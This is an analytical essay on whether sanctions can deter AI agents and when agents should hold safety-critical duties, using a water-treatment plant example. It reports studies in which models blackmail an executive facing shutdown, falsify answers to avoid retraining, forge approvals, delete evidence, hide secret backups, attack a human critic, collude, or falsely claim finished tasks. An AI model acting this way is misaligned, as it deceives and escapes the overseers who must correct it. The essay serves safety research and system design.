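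Garzón would have a good defence under the substitution test, because Spanish investigators had examined six other derailments in which drivers entered a curve too fast. Rafaela Vasquez would have a weaker one, because most drivers would recognise that streaming a television show makes them more likely to miss a pedestrian. But Reason wants investigators to apply the tests separately to each unsafe act, so they would also have to judge Uber's decision to leave one person alone in the car, which the criminal case against Vasquez did not address.

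Lord Denning, a British judge, held in 1978 that in some jobs a single failure to meet the required standard could justify dismissal, because the consequences could be so serious. James Reason replies that every pilot and control room operator will eventually make a mistake, so employers who followed this rule would have to dismiss them all.

Dekker's objection in *Just Culture* (2007) is harder to answer. He argues that people decide where the line falls between honest mistakes and recklessness, and that what matters is who has the power to draw it. A manager who classifies an operator's mistake as reckless may be protecting herself. Denmark's law reduces this problem by preventing officials from using reports against the people who file them, but that immunity doesn't apply after an accident. A company can also claim to have a just culture while blaming its staff. Ivaldi and colleagues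 describe how an airline might investigate the whole system and then merely retrain the operators because that is cheaper.

None of this is a reason to spare the managers of the water plant if they remove the independent shut-off valve to save money. Their decision would be deliberate, with time to consider the danger and the penalty they might face, so the threat of punishment could influence them in a way it could not influence Garzón. Under the foresight test, investigators would ask whether an average manager would recognise that removing the valve made an outbreak more likely. If an engineer had warned the managers in writing, the answer would be easy. Without a warning, the managers could argue that the agent had dosed the water correctly for two years, and the investigators would have to decide whether relying on that record was an honest mistake.

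## Could sanctions work on an AI agent itself?

Managers can consider the penalty before they remove the water plant's shut-off valve to save money. Could the plant's AI agent do the same before it widens an alarm threshold? A threat deters only if its target will still exist when the penalty comes, has something to lose, knows about the penalty, and can choose differently because of it.

### The four conditions

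It is harder to say what counts as the same AI agent over time than what counts as the same person. A foreman who underdoses the water on Monday is the same person when the inspector arrives on Thursday. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a call to a language model often keeps nothing from the previous call unless developers build a memory around it. If an AI agent did the foreman's job, that memory might be a file of notes, which the managers could copy to ten other plants or give to a different model. An inspector who wanted to punish the agent for Monday's mistake would have to decide whether the agent was the notes, the model or every copy of it.

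Owners can also avoid a penalty by changing the agent. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that copying or restarting an agent costs almost nothing. A developer could alter 1% of a penalised model's parameters and present the result as a new model with a clean record.

An AI agent has no salary, licence or liberty to lose. DeBardeleben thinks most systems in use today also have no lasting preferences about their own future, and he calls the resulting mismatch between people and machines "accountability asymmetry". But an agent does pursue a task, and it can't finish the task if somebody switches it off or takes away its tools. In some experiments, models have acted to prevent that.

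The easiest condition to meet is that the agent knows the penalty, because managers can write it into the instructions the agent receives before every decision. Many American doctors, by contrast, know little about the malpractice law that is meant to deter them.

Instructions also change what a language model does, so the condition about choice seems to hold too. DeBardeleben warns against reading too much into this. An agent may correctly predict that loosening a check will hide a problem and loosen it anyway, because its deployment rewards finishing the job and the agent does not bear the consequences.

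### Penalties and repairs

If the agent wrongly cuts the dose, the managers can retrain the model, take away its access to the alarms or replace it. DeBardeleben argues that these steps work differently from the training course, suspension and dismissal they resemble. A foreman knows beforehand that a suspension would damage his future, so the prospect can influence his decision. Retraining changes the model after the decision. One test is whether a measure would work if nobody expected it. Retraining would, but a penalty can't deter someone who doesn't expect it.

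Idowu and colleagues list three kinds of sanction for AI agents. Two of them, removing an agent's capabilities and excluding it from a market, restrict what the agent can do, whether or not it cares about being punished. The third, lowering the agent's score, can deter some systems. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high without any agreement. The researchers then deducted points from programs that charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the deduction grew, and approached zero when it was large.

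All four conditions held in that simulation. The same programs played throughout, their designers had defined the programs' objectives, and the programs learned about the penalty by incurring it while they could still change their behaviour. A language model normally stops learning before deployment, so a bad score at the water plant would not change the model unless somebody used the score to retrain it.

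### Telling an agent about a fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether a stated penalty makes agents more obedient. Twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants at a simulated company and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. The study varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times.

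When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. Adding an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine lowered obedience in seven models, in some by only a run or two, and raised it in none. Gemini 3 Flash's obedience fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

In the table, five models obeyed less when a small fine accompanied a neutral wording, which said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases.

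| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

The small fine equalled the $2,400 the company saved, so breaking the rule was profitable on average unless an audit was certain. Shavell's theory predicts that a company would break the rule on those terms, but it doesn't explain why a small fine should be worse than no fine. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the same effect in parents, more of whom came late after daycare centres introduced a fine for collecting children late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price.

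The company would have paid this fine, and the agents would have lost nothing. They weighed a possible loss to their employer, much as a purchasing clerk might. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty in the instructions can change an agent's choice, but not that the agent minds the penalty.

Other messages had effects at least as large. With the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok obeyed the rule 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when the agent learned that a regulator had fined another company. When the user set an urgent deadline under the same conditions, every model obeyed the rule 9% of the time or less.

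Managers at the water plant might tell the AI controller that the company faces a fine if the chlorine is too low. Some models could then compare the fine with the price of chlorine. For such models, Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving out the amount of the fine and stating rules as commands. Neither step would protect the town if an urgent message, such as one about a chlorine shortage, persuaded the controller to add too little. This is another reason to build the limit into the shut-off valve.

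### Sanctions inside a game

Some researchers have given agents something of their own to lose, if only points or simulated profits. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language model agents run competing companies and choose how much of several products to sell. Without intervention, the agents tended to divide the market between them, and half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in their instructions made no reliable difference. The researchers then published a list of offences and sanctions, and a separate program checked the market results for offences and applied the sanctions. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of 90 runs.

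This is the best evidence so far that enforced sanctions can influence language model agents. But the agents in that version also saw more public information about the rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalties. Their only goal was profit, which a penalty could easily reduce.

Sanctions can backfire when agents impose them on one another. In a public goods game, each player keeps its tokens or puts them into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People usually contribute more if they can pay to punish players who hold back. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that spent the most on punishment had the largest drops in contributions, while contributions did not change for the two models that never punished. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports almost no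 link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next. In contrast, all eight agents in a preliminary simulation, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), became cooperative once their instructions stated a high cost of punishment.

These agents pursue points only because their instructions tell them to. The water plant's managers could also give their agent a score and deduct points whenever the meter read outside the limits. The agent could then protect its score by dosing well or by changing the meter's readings.

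### What models do when they face a loss

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment*, in which AI agents harm the people they work for to pursue their own goals. While handling email for a fictional company, models read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Some threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*. The threat of replacement influenced the models' behavior, as a deterrent must, but it led some to blackmail rather than to better work.

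Models differ in how they respond to a threat. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents in a simulated world were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, while none of the five other models attacked. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually shared its energy.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to the prospect of retraining. They collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, for example because the task would support mass surveillance. Other models had to say whether the first model had followed the instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

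In one version, the prompt added that developers would use "no" answers to train future models out of such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. It was wrong 16.7% of the time when the prompt reversed the consequence, so that "yes" answers would count against the behaviour, and 27.8% of the time when the prompt stated no consequence. Some models gave the wrong answer even when they could decline to answer.

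GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases under the first prompt. That comparison is unfair to Claude, because the researchers picked subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. The tests of the Claude models, though, differed only in the stated consequence. The prospect of retraining led them to falsify the record that would have triggered it.

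Lynch and colleagues also describe one case that resembles a threatened suspension and one that resembles a dismissal. In the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro was running a simulated company's cybersecurity when it made unauthorised changes and forged a colleague's approval. It deleted files after learning that it could lose the right to edit the system for making such changes. In the second simulation, it backed up its memory on a public website when its operator asked it to shut down. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the visible copy and made a secret one.

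#### What the simulations can show

Lynch and colleagues searched for situations in which models would misbehave, and usually tested each model only 20 times in each situation. Their results show that the prospect of a loss can lead a model to conceal its conduct, but not how often this would happen at a real water plant.

Good results are also hard to interpret. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic. In its report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it does not trust such tests to represent real situations, because the model often recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

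Models often behave better when a scenario seems artificial. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. GPT-4o's attack rate in the survival simulation fell from 83.3% to 16.7% when the prompt described a game. This suggests that tests may understate the danger, but the pattern has exceptions. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its employer's work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

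In the most serious real incident, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. DeBardeleben argues that the attack is not evidence of a drive to survive, because the agents were still pursuing the objective that OpenAI had assigned.

Anthropic reduced the blackmail by retraining its models, without threatening them. Training a model on examples of it behaving well in similar scenarios only cut its rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%.

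### Giving an agent something to lose

Some lawyers and researchers propose using law to create the conditions for deterrence that AI agents lack. They often borrow from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the victims when the owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest treating some AI agents the same way. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize its funds or order its software to stop.

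Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind regard legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. An agent could be subject to penalties without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. For agents with known owners, they borrow the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner gave a slave to trade with and that limited the owner's liability for the slave's dealings. The modern version would be a deposit or insurance policy attached to each agent.

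Limiting the owner's liability would weaken its incentive to be careful, just as having few assets does in Shavell's theory. If victims could claim only from a fund of 100,000 attached to the agent, the second chlorine meter in the earlier example would save the company 500 a year, half of what the meter costs.

*Of, for, and by the people* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) makes a more general version of this objection. The European Parliament had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". The paper warned that people would use this status to shield themselves from liability, and that anyone the robot harmed might have nobody to hold to account. Leibo and colleagues reply that a rule requiring a human owner fails when nobody can find one. Their argument is a good one where agents have outlived or lost their owners, but it doesn't apply to the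 water plant's agent, which has an owner.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch asked in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) whether criminal law could punish an AI system directly. They thought it could in principle, much as it punishes companies. A conviction might show victims that society condemned what had happened, and it might deter the people who develop and own such systems, rather than the systems themselves. Abbott and Sarch rejected the idea because it would require giving AI systems legal personality and because smaller changes would achieve much of the same. One of these was to name a responsible person in advance, as Britain has since done for self-driving cars.

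In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to deter the AI system itself. They consider future systems whose goals conflict with those of people. A system that can own nothing, they argue, has little to gain from peaceful dealings and nothing for a court to take away. If it could hold property, make contracts and sue, it would have reasons to cooperate and something to lose. The argument assumes a system with lasting goals of its own, so it has little bearing on an agent whose goals come from a file of instructions and end when the managers delete the file.

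Any of these schemes would also have to stop a penalised agent from starting again under another name, as some directors do when they close an indebted company and open a new one. Leibo and colleagues propose registering agents and having the providers of large models refuse to serve any agent that has lost its registration. An agent running on a freely downloadable model could keep operating without those providers.

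The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects. These laws should not prevent a state from requiring a company to insure its agent, because the duty would fall on the company.

### Reasons to hide faults

If engineers did build an agent that cared about its own future, and the water plant's managers withdrew agents that made mistakes, the agent would benefit when nobody discovered its mistakes. It would benefit even more if nobody could switch it off. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep its authority. Penalties would deter it only if the managers could impose them reliably and without giving it new reasons to evade control.

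The false chlorine readings at Walkerton and the fall in Dutch air traffic controllers' reports suggest that people face the same temptation. An AI agent may have more opportunity to hide things, because it can write much of the record of its own work and may be able to copy itself. Gemini's deleted files and secret backup fit the objection, although they are isolated cases from simulations.

An agent that is indifferent to being switched off has an advantage, because it won't resist a manager who shuts it down and has no motive to hide a bad dose to keep its position. Engineers can't guarantee this indifference just by leaving out a wish to survive, since any agent with a task has some reason to keep running until it finishes. But adding such a wish on purpose would make the problem worse.

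One reply is to use rewards instead of penalties. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models playing a public goods game rewarded other players more often than they punished them, while people punished more often. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, compared with 18.3 for people, so cooperation didn't depend on frequent punishment. But losing an expected reward works much like paying a fine, so an agent rewarded for a clean record has the same reason to hide a bad dose as an agent fined for a bad one.

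Reputation has the same weakness. Idowu and colleagues describe trust scores that would steer valuable work away from agents with a poor record, but an agent could protect its score by concealing its mistakes or attacking its critics. Lynch and colleagues mention a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

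A better approach is to reward the agent for reporting its mistakes. Idowu and colleagues base one proposal on competition law, under which the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by confessing first. An agent that reported a fault promptly would likewise keep its full score. Denmark's scheme for aviation staff works in a similar way. At the water plant, the managers could score the agent on how accurately it reports its own bad doses, regardless of how many there are. They would have to check its reports against laboratory samples that it could not alter, and make sure that it wasn't making small mistakes just to report them.

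## When should an AI agent be given a safety-critical responsibility?

Rewarding the water plant's agent for reporting its bad doses might make its reports more honest, but it would not make the agent answerable for the town's water. Some people conclude that an agent should never be in charge of the water at all. Their argument is short:

1. Only a controller that others can hold to account should have safety-critical authority, meaning authority whose misuse could kill or seriously injure people.
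2. Nobody can hold an AI agent to account.
3. Therefore no AI agent should have safety-critical authority.

The second premise is nearly true of today's agents. An investigator can question an agent, but its answers may not explain its conduct, and penalties influence it unreliably, if at all. The argument therefore depends on the first premise.

### Does safety require an accountable controller?

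The first premise, that only controllers that can be held accountable should have safety-critical authority, is false as it stands. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS and reactor protection systems can't be held accountable, yet giving them this authority has made people safer. One could defend the premise by arguing that manufacturers, operators and regulators remain accountable for these machines, but it would then require only an accountable party somewhere above the controller. An AI agent with an owner can meet that requirement as easily as TCAS does.

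There are two reasons to want the controller itself to be accountable. One is that victims deserve to have somebody answer for the harm, but a company or an official can do that without having issued the command. The other is that a controller with something to lose may take more care. Evidence on deterrence suggests that this is true mostly of deliberate choices, and mostly when people expect to get caught. Accountability did little to prevent the train crash at Angrois, where the driver lost track of where he was, or the water contamination in Walkerton, where staff made up their readings.

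How much accountability matters therefore depends on how many choices the controller has. A beacon that brakes a speeding train has none, because engineers settled its response when they installed it. A foreman decides every day whether to take an extra sample, whether to call the health office and whether to admit a mistake. The premise that a controller should have something to lose is more defensible if it covers only cases like the foreman's, where safety depends on the controller's own choices and nobody can settle them beforehand or catch the bad ones in time.

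This version permits TCAS and rules out giving the water plant's agent a terminal on the plant's network. It leaves open whether the agent may set the chlorine dose, because that depends on the rest of the system.

### Accountability asymmetry

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes a stronger case without claiming that every controller must be accountable. His "accountability asymmetry" concerns when the consequences are felt as well as who bears them. A person feels the threat of losing her job while she decides whether to cut a corner, but a company faces liability for an agent's shortcut only afterwards.

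His main example is an agent whose job is to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing on a supercomputer. The agent can read the logs, change the settings and resubmit the run. The failure may mean that something is wrong with the physics. The agent could get the run to finish by adding artificial damping, accepting less precise results, or removing the check that reveals the problem, but each of these would hide what the scientists need to know. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career.

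Better training makes such shortcuts less likely, and DeBardeleben considers it essential. But he points out that even developers don't rely on training alone. When Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported low levels of misbehaviour but still limited who could use the less restricted Mythos, because the model's hacking skills could do serious damage.

DeBardeleben doesn't measure how much safety is lost when a controller cannot be held accountable. The loss is small where accountability did little for safety, as seems to have been the case in much of medicine. He also accepts that many AI systems will do many tasks better than many people. But a foreman has reasons to be careful besides keeping his job, such as pride in his work and neighbours who drink the water. A company that replaces him with an AI has to find substitutes for those reasons too.

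#### The autopilot reply

DeBardeleben considers the objection that the law holds the people who design and use an autopilot or a medical device accountable, not the device, and could treat AI agents the same way. He partly agrees, but argues that a company's liability has to be turned into controls on the agent before the agent acts. Otherwise, the liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact".

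An autopilot also differs from an agent in that engineers write down what it will do and test it against that description. A company that fears a lawsuit can review each command and change those it considers dangerous. Boeing's engineers chose the single sensor and the 2.5 degrees for MCAS, and they could have chosen differently. Because the company made the machine's decisions in advance, a threat against the company could influence them.

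The water plant's managers gave their agent access to the alarms, but they did not decide that it would widen an alarm threshold at 3 a.m. Fear of a penalty could therefore have influenced only their decision to grant that access.

This counter-reply is sound, but it doesn't rule out agents. If conventional equipment keeps every dose within safe limits, the managers can verify those limits in advance, even though they can't verify which dose the agent will choose. The equipment would have to adjust the limits to the flow and condition of the incoming water, since a dose that is enough at midnight may be too little at breakfast. But engineers know how to specify and test such equipment, so the company's liability affects the limits much as it affects an autopilot's commands.

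### A claimed proof that accountability must fail

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) goes much further than DeBardeleben. It claims to prove that once AI agents become autonomous enough, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can be legitimate, however much oversight or auditing there is.

They consider a group of people and AI agents who jointly produce an outcome, and divide responsibility for it into shares. An AI agent can have a share in their model, which already departs from the view that nobody can hold one to account. A legitimate division must satisfy four axioms:

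- **Attributability:** a member has a share only if its action changed the chance of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the member knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Their theorem applies to feedback loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. If Λ is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in a loop, they argue, the loop has some outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ.

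The foreseeability bound limits each share to at most 1 − Λ, so the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires the shares to total 1. The two conditions conflict when *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

At the water plant, the operator and the agent form a loop of two, so the threshold is 0.5. If the agent scored 0.8 on the first number and 0.9 on the second, Λ would be 0.72. Each could then have at most 28% of the responsibility, and 44% would belong to nobody.

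#### What is wrong with the foreseeability bound

The foreseeability bound is the weak point, because it caps a share of responsibility at a probability, and the two are different kinds of quantity. Suppose a driver races through a village at night, taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, and does kill someone. No other person or AI was involved. Under the axiom, she has at most a thousandth of the responsibility, and the rest belongs to nobody. Courts ask whether she should have foreseen the danger. If so, she is fully responsible, however unlikely the death was.

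The axioms therefore conflict even for one person taking an ordinary risk, so we learn little about AI from their conflict in a loop of people and machines. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. This is false for rare accidents, which are most of what safety engineers worry about.

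The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two parties to 0.9 for ten, which oddly implies that responsibility gets easier to assign as more parties join. This is the opposite of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, in which responsibility gets harder to assign as more people contribute.

#### Do real deployments meet its conditions?

Even if the axioms were right, few known systems would be above the threshold. The theorem exempts any arrangement without a feedback loop, such as one where officials review AI drafts and the AI does not revise them in response. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of a hospital where three AI agents support five physicians, the lowest autonomy score in the loop is 0.175, and the threshold is 0.667. Their example of a trading firm with eight AI agents scores 0.621. It exceeds the threshold only when they raise the agents' autonomy until the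 score is 0.70, and then 10% of the responsibility is left over.

These systems are invented, as are the 3,000 random ones in the researchers' computer experiments. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments check the model's consistency rather than its fit to the world. They also note that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a group. The law has long allowed this, since a company can owe all of a debt that no single employee could have foreseen.

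A useful idea in the paper is that a supervisor can prevent only what she can predict. If the water plant's operator commits to a dose before she sees the agent's proposal, the managers can record how often the two doses differ. A rising rate would be a sign that her supervision was becoming nominal. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest keeping AI agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses while a decision is still open. An agent that could adapt might learn which proposals a tired operator approves.

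### Proposals for dividing the work

If an agent has nothing to lose, its managers have to build the discipline it lacks into the system around it. DeBardeleben calls his version of this "engineered heterogeneity", under which the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

In his scheme, a proposer drafts a change and a critic examines it together with the evidence. A gate holds sensitive changes for further approval. The component that carries out changes can work only in a restricted area, and a monitor watches it. Later, an auditor reviews the whole record. The auditor's task differs from the critic's because some dangers build up over many decisions. An agent might gain a little more access each week, always for a good reason, until it can do things nobody would have agreed to at the start.

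A second AI model may not be an independent critic. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. He recommends using models from different developers, but warns that models trained on similar text will still share many faults. He thinks the separation is strongest when the critic is built independently and also has different information and different powers. At the water plant, a second meter with its own simple program would be a better critic than a second language model reading the first meter.

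#### Google DeepMind's framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) focuses on the task instead of the agent. It lists eleven features of a task that should affect whether and how to delegate it, including how easy the result is to verify and whether the action is reversible.

Verification comes first in their framework. A delegator should hand over a task only if there is a precise way to check the outcome. Otherwise, the delegator should split the task until each part can be checked this way. For example, a delegator could assign "keep the chlorine at the outlet between these two values" but not "keep the water safe," which is too vague to check precisely.

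Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should get access to critical infrastructure only when needed, only for the current task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of its work to another agent should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, it should cancel the permissions of every agent in the delegation chain.

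They also propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent cannot pay damages, so the first option works only if a company has agreed beforehand to pay them. At the water plant, where the agent orders chlorine through a supplier's agent, the contract would have to specify which company pays.

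The framework is a proposal without experiments, and much of it concerns future markets in which agents hire one another. It acknowledges that monitoring an agent closely enough for a high-consequence task may be so expensive that a person would be cheaper.

#### Limits derived with STPA

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to work out what an agent's tools should be allowed to do. The example is an agent that reschedules clashing appointments and emails the people affected. In one scenario, a user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, and the agent mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues.

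They begin by identifying the people affected and what each of them values, and they count harm to any of those values as a loss. If the user values privacy, for example, a leak is a loss. They derive requirements from the losses, then turn them into rules precise enough for a program to enforce, such as a rule that no email may contain information that is private to someone other than its recipient. The program intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, so the agent cannot get around the rule by persuasion.

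The rules have four tiers, which could apply to the water plant like this:

| Tier | Rule for the water plant's agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Any command to the alarm settings or the shut-off valve |
| Require | A reading from the second meter after each change of dose |
| Allow | Doses within the range that engineers have shown to be safe |
| Confirm | Doses outside that range, which wait for the operator |

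Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. Software searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. It quickly found leaks when there were no rules but none once the rules were in place, and the agent could still move appointments and notify people. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. If a fouled meter's reading is labeled trustworthy, the program will approve the wrong dose.

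They recommend narrow agents because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. But they say that in safety-critical settings, it may be best to give an agent very little autonomy or not to use one at all.

#### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe it as the first governance framework devoted to agents and say it makes four recommendations: limit the risks through design, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to take responsibility.

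These recommendations agree with the engineering proposals, and their order makes sense because it is hard to hold anyone meaningfully accountable for an agent with unlimited access. But "meaningfully" needs to be defined here, as it does in laws on human oversight. Otherwise, a plant could name an accountable manager who has no second meter, no time to look at one and no power to change the agent.

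### A test for each responsibility

Taken together, these arguments suggest that managers shouldn't ask whether an agent is trustworthy in general. They should take its proposed duties one at a time and give it a duty only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The duty is narrow.
2. Someone or something other than the agent can check the result in time.
3. Either the action is reversible before it does harm, or an independent interlock stops it.
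4. A named party above the agent has the authority, feedback, time and competence to step in.

A safety-critical duty should be narrow enough that engineers can list every command the agent can issue and the worst that each could do. What the agent can do matters more than what its instructions tell it to do, so the limits should be built into its tools. This condition addresses the autopilot problem because it lets a liable company examine the agent's limits in advance, even though it can't examine the agent's choices.

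The result of a safety-critical task should be checkable without relying on the agent's own report. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents go wrong. The agents had email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

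The researchers were looking for failures, so their study shows that they happen, but not how often. They also concluded that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person. The water plant's managers therefore need something other than the agent to decide when to call the operator.

**Reversibility or an interlock.** An action is reversible here if a mistake can be noticed and corrected before it does harm. Suppose water takes 40 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the outlet. A second meter that detects low chlorine within 10 minutes leaves half an hour to act. A laboratory result that arrives after six hours comes too late, because people are already drinking the water.

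How well an interlock protects the town depends on how reliable it is and how often the agent makes it necessary. Suppose the shut-off valve fails to close once in every 1,000 times that it should. If the agent sends out one dangerous dose a year, bad water will get past the valve about once in 1,000 years. If an update to the model raises this to one dose a day, bad water will get past about once in three years. The managers should therefore count how often the valve closes, and take the duty away from the agent if the number rises.

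The fourth condition is that a party above the agent has both the accountability that the agent lacks and the power to intervene. The time this party needs is again the easiest part to calculate. If the plant's equipment holds 20 unusual doses per shift for the operator to check, checking them takes her 40 minutes. If a company put her in charge of 12 such plants, checking would fill her whole eight-hour shift. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research for the number of agents that one person can supervise reliably, and note that it varies with the task.

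### Four duties at the water plant

In the table, "alone" means that the agent acts without anything else examining the action first. The fourth condition still applies.

| Duty | Narrow? | Checkable in time by others? | Reversible or interlocked? | Party above | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order extra laboratory samples | Yes | Yes, the laboratory sees every order | Yes, a needless sample only costs money | Laboratory manager | Alone |
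| Set the chlorine dose | Yes, within fixed limits | Yes, with a second meter | Only with the shut-off valve | Shift operator | With a check |
| Change alarm thresholds | Yes | No, a bad threshold may go unnoticed until an alarm fails to sound | No | Operator, who depends on the alarms | Not |
| Decide whether to keep supplying water in an emergency | No | No, there is no measurement of the right answer | No | Plant's manager and health officials, who should decide themselves | Not |

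#### Extra samples

A foreman might take an extra sample because the water looks odd. An agent could do the same in response to subtler signs, such as a slow change in several readings at once. If it misses something, the town is no worse off than it would have been without the agent.

That is true only while the agent's samples are in addition to the regular schedule. If the managers cut that schedule because the agent now decides when to sample, a missed sample would be dangerous and nobody would notice it. The duty would then fail the second condition, even though its wording on the agent's task list might not have changed.

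#### The dose

Dosing passes the test because of the second meter, the shut-off valve and the limits on the agent. The US military's software control categories also depend on such safeguards.

Without the valve, the agent should not hold the duty, even after two years without a bad dose. By the statistical rule testers use for rare failures, two clean years show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.5 bad doses a year. That record also doesn't show how the agent would perform in conditions it hasn't met, or how the next model the supplier installs would perform.

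#### The alarms

The duty of setting alarm thresholds is easy to describe, and a change is easy to undo once someone notices it, but the alarms are part of the operator's feedback. An agent that can widen the thresholds can make its own mistakes harder to see, whether it widens them to hide something or only to stop an interruption. The agent may suggest a new threshold and give its reasons, but an engineer should decide after looking at the plant's past readings herself. Thresholds change rarely, so she can give each suggestion proper attention, which nobody could do for 480 doses a shift.

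#### The emergency

Suppose the valve has closed, the stored water will last four more hours, and no one knows yet why the chlorine is low. Someone has to choose between sending out poorly treated water with a warning to boil it and leaving the town without water for drinking or fighting fires.

Choosing which districts get water in a shortage depends on how people weigh one danger against another, so no instrument can show that the choice was correct. Residents will disagree about it afterwards, and they should be able to question whoever decided and remove that person if the answers are bad. This accountability is valuable even if it deters nobody. An AI agent could still help by estimating how long the water will last and which districts depend on it most.

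### What the test leaves to judgement

The test leaves out who would do the job if the agent didn't. In Walkerton, the alternative was a crew that skipped most of the measurements. A foreman dosing by hand without a valve also fails the third condition, and engineers have often accepted this because they trusted him. Managers who refuse an agent should ask whether the foreman's accountability makes up for the missing valve. It will often be better to fit the valve, whoever sets the dose.

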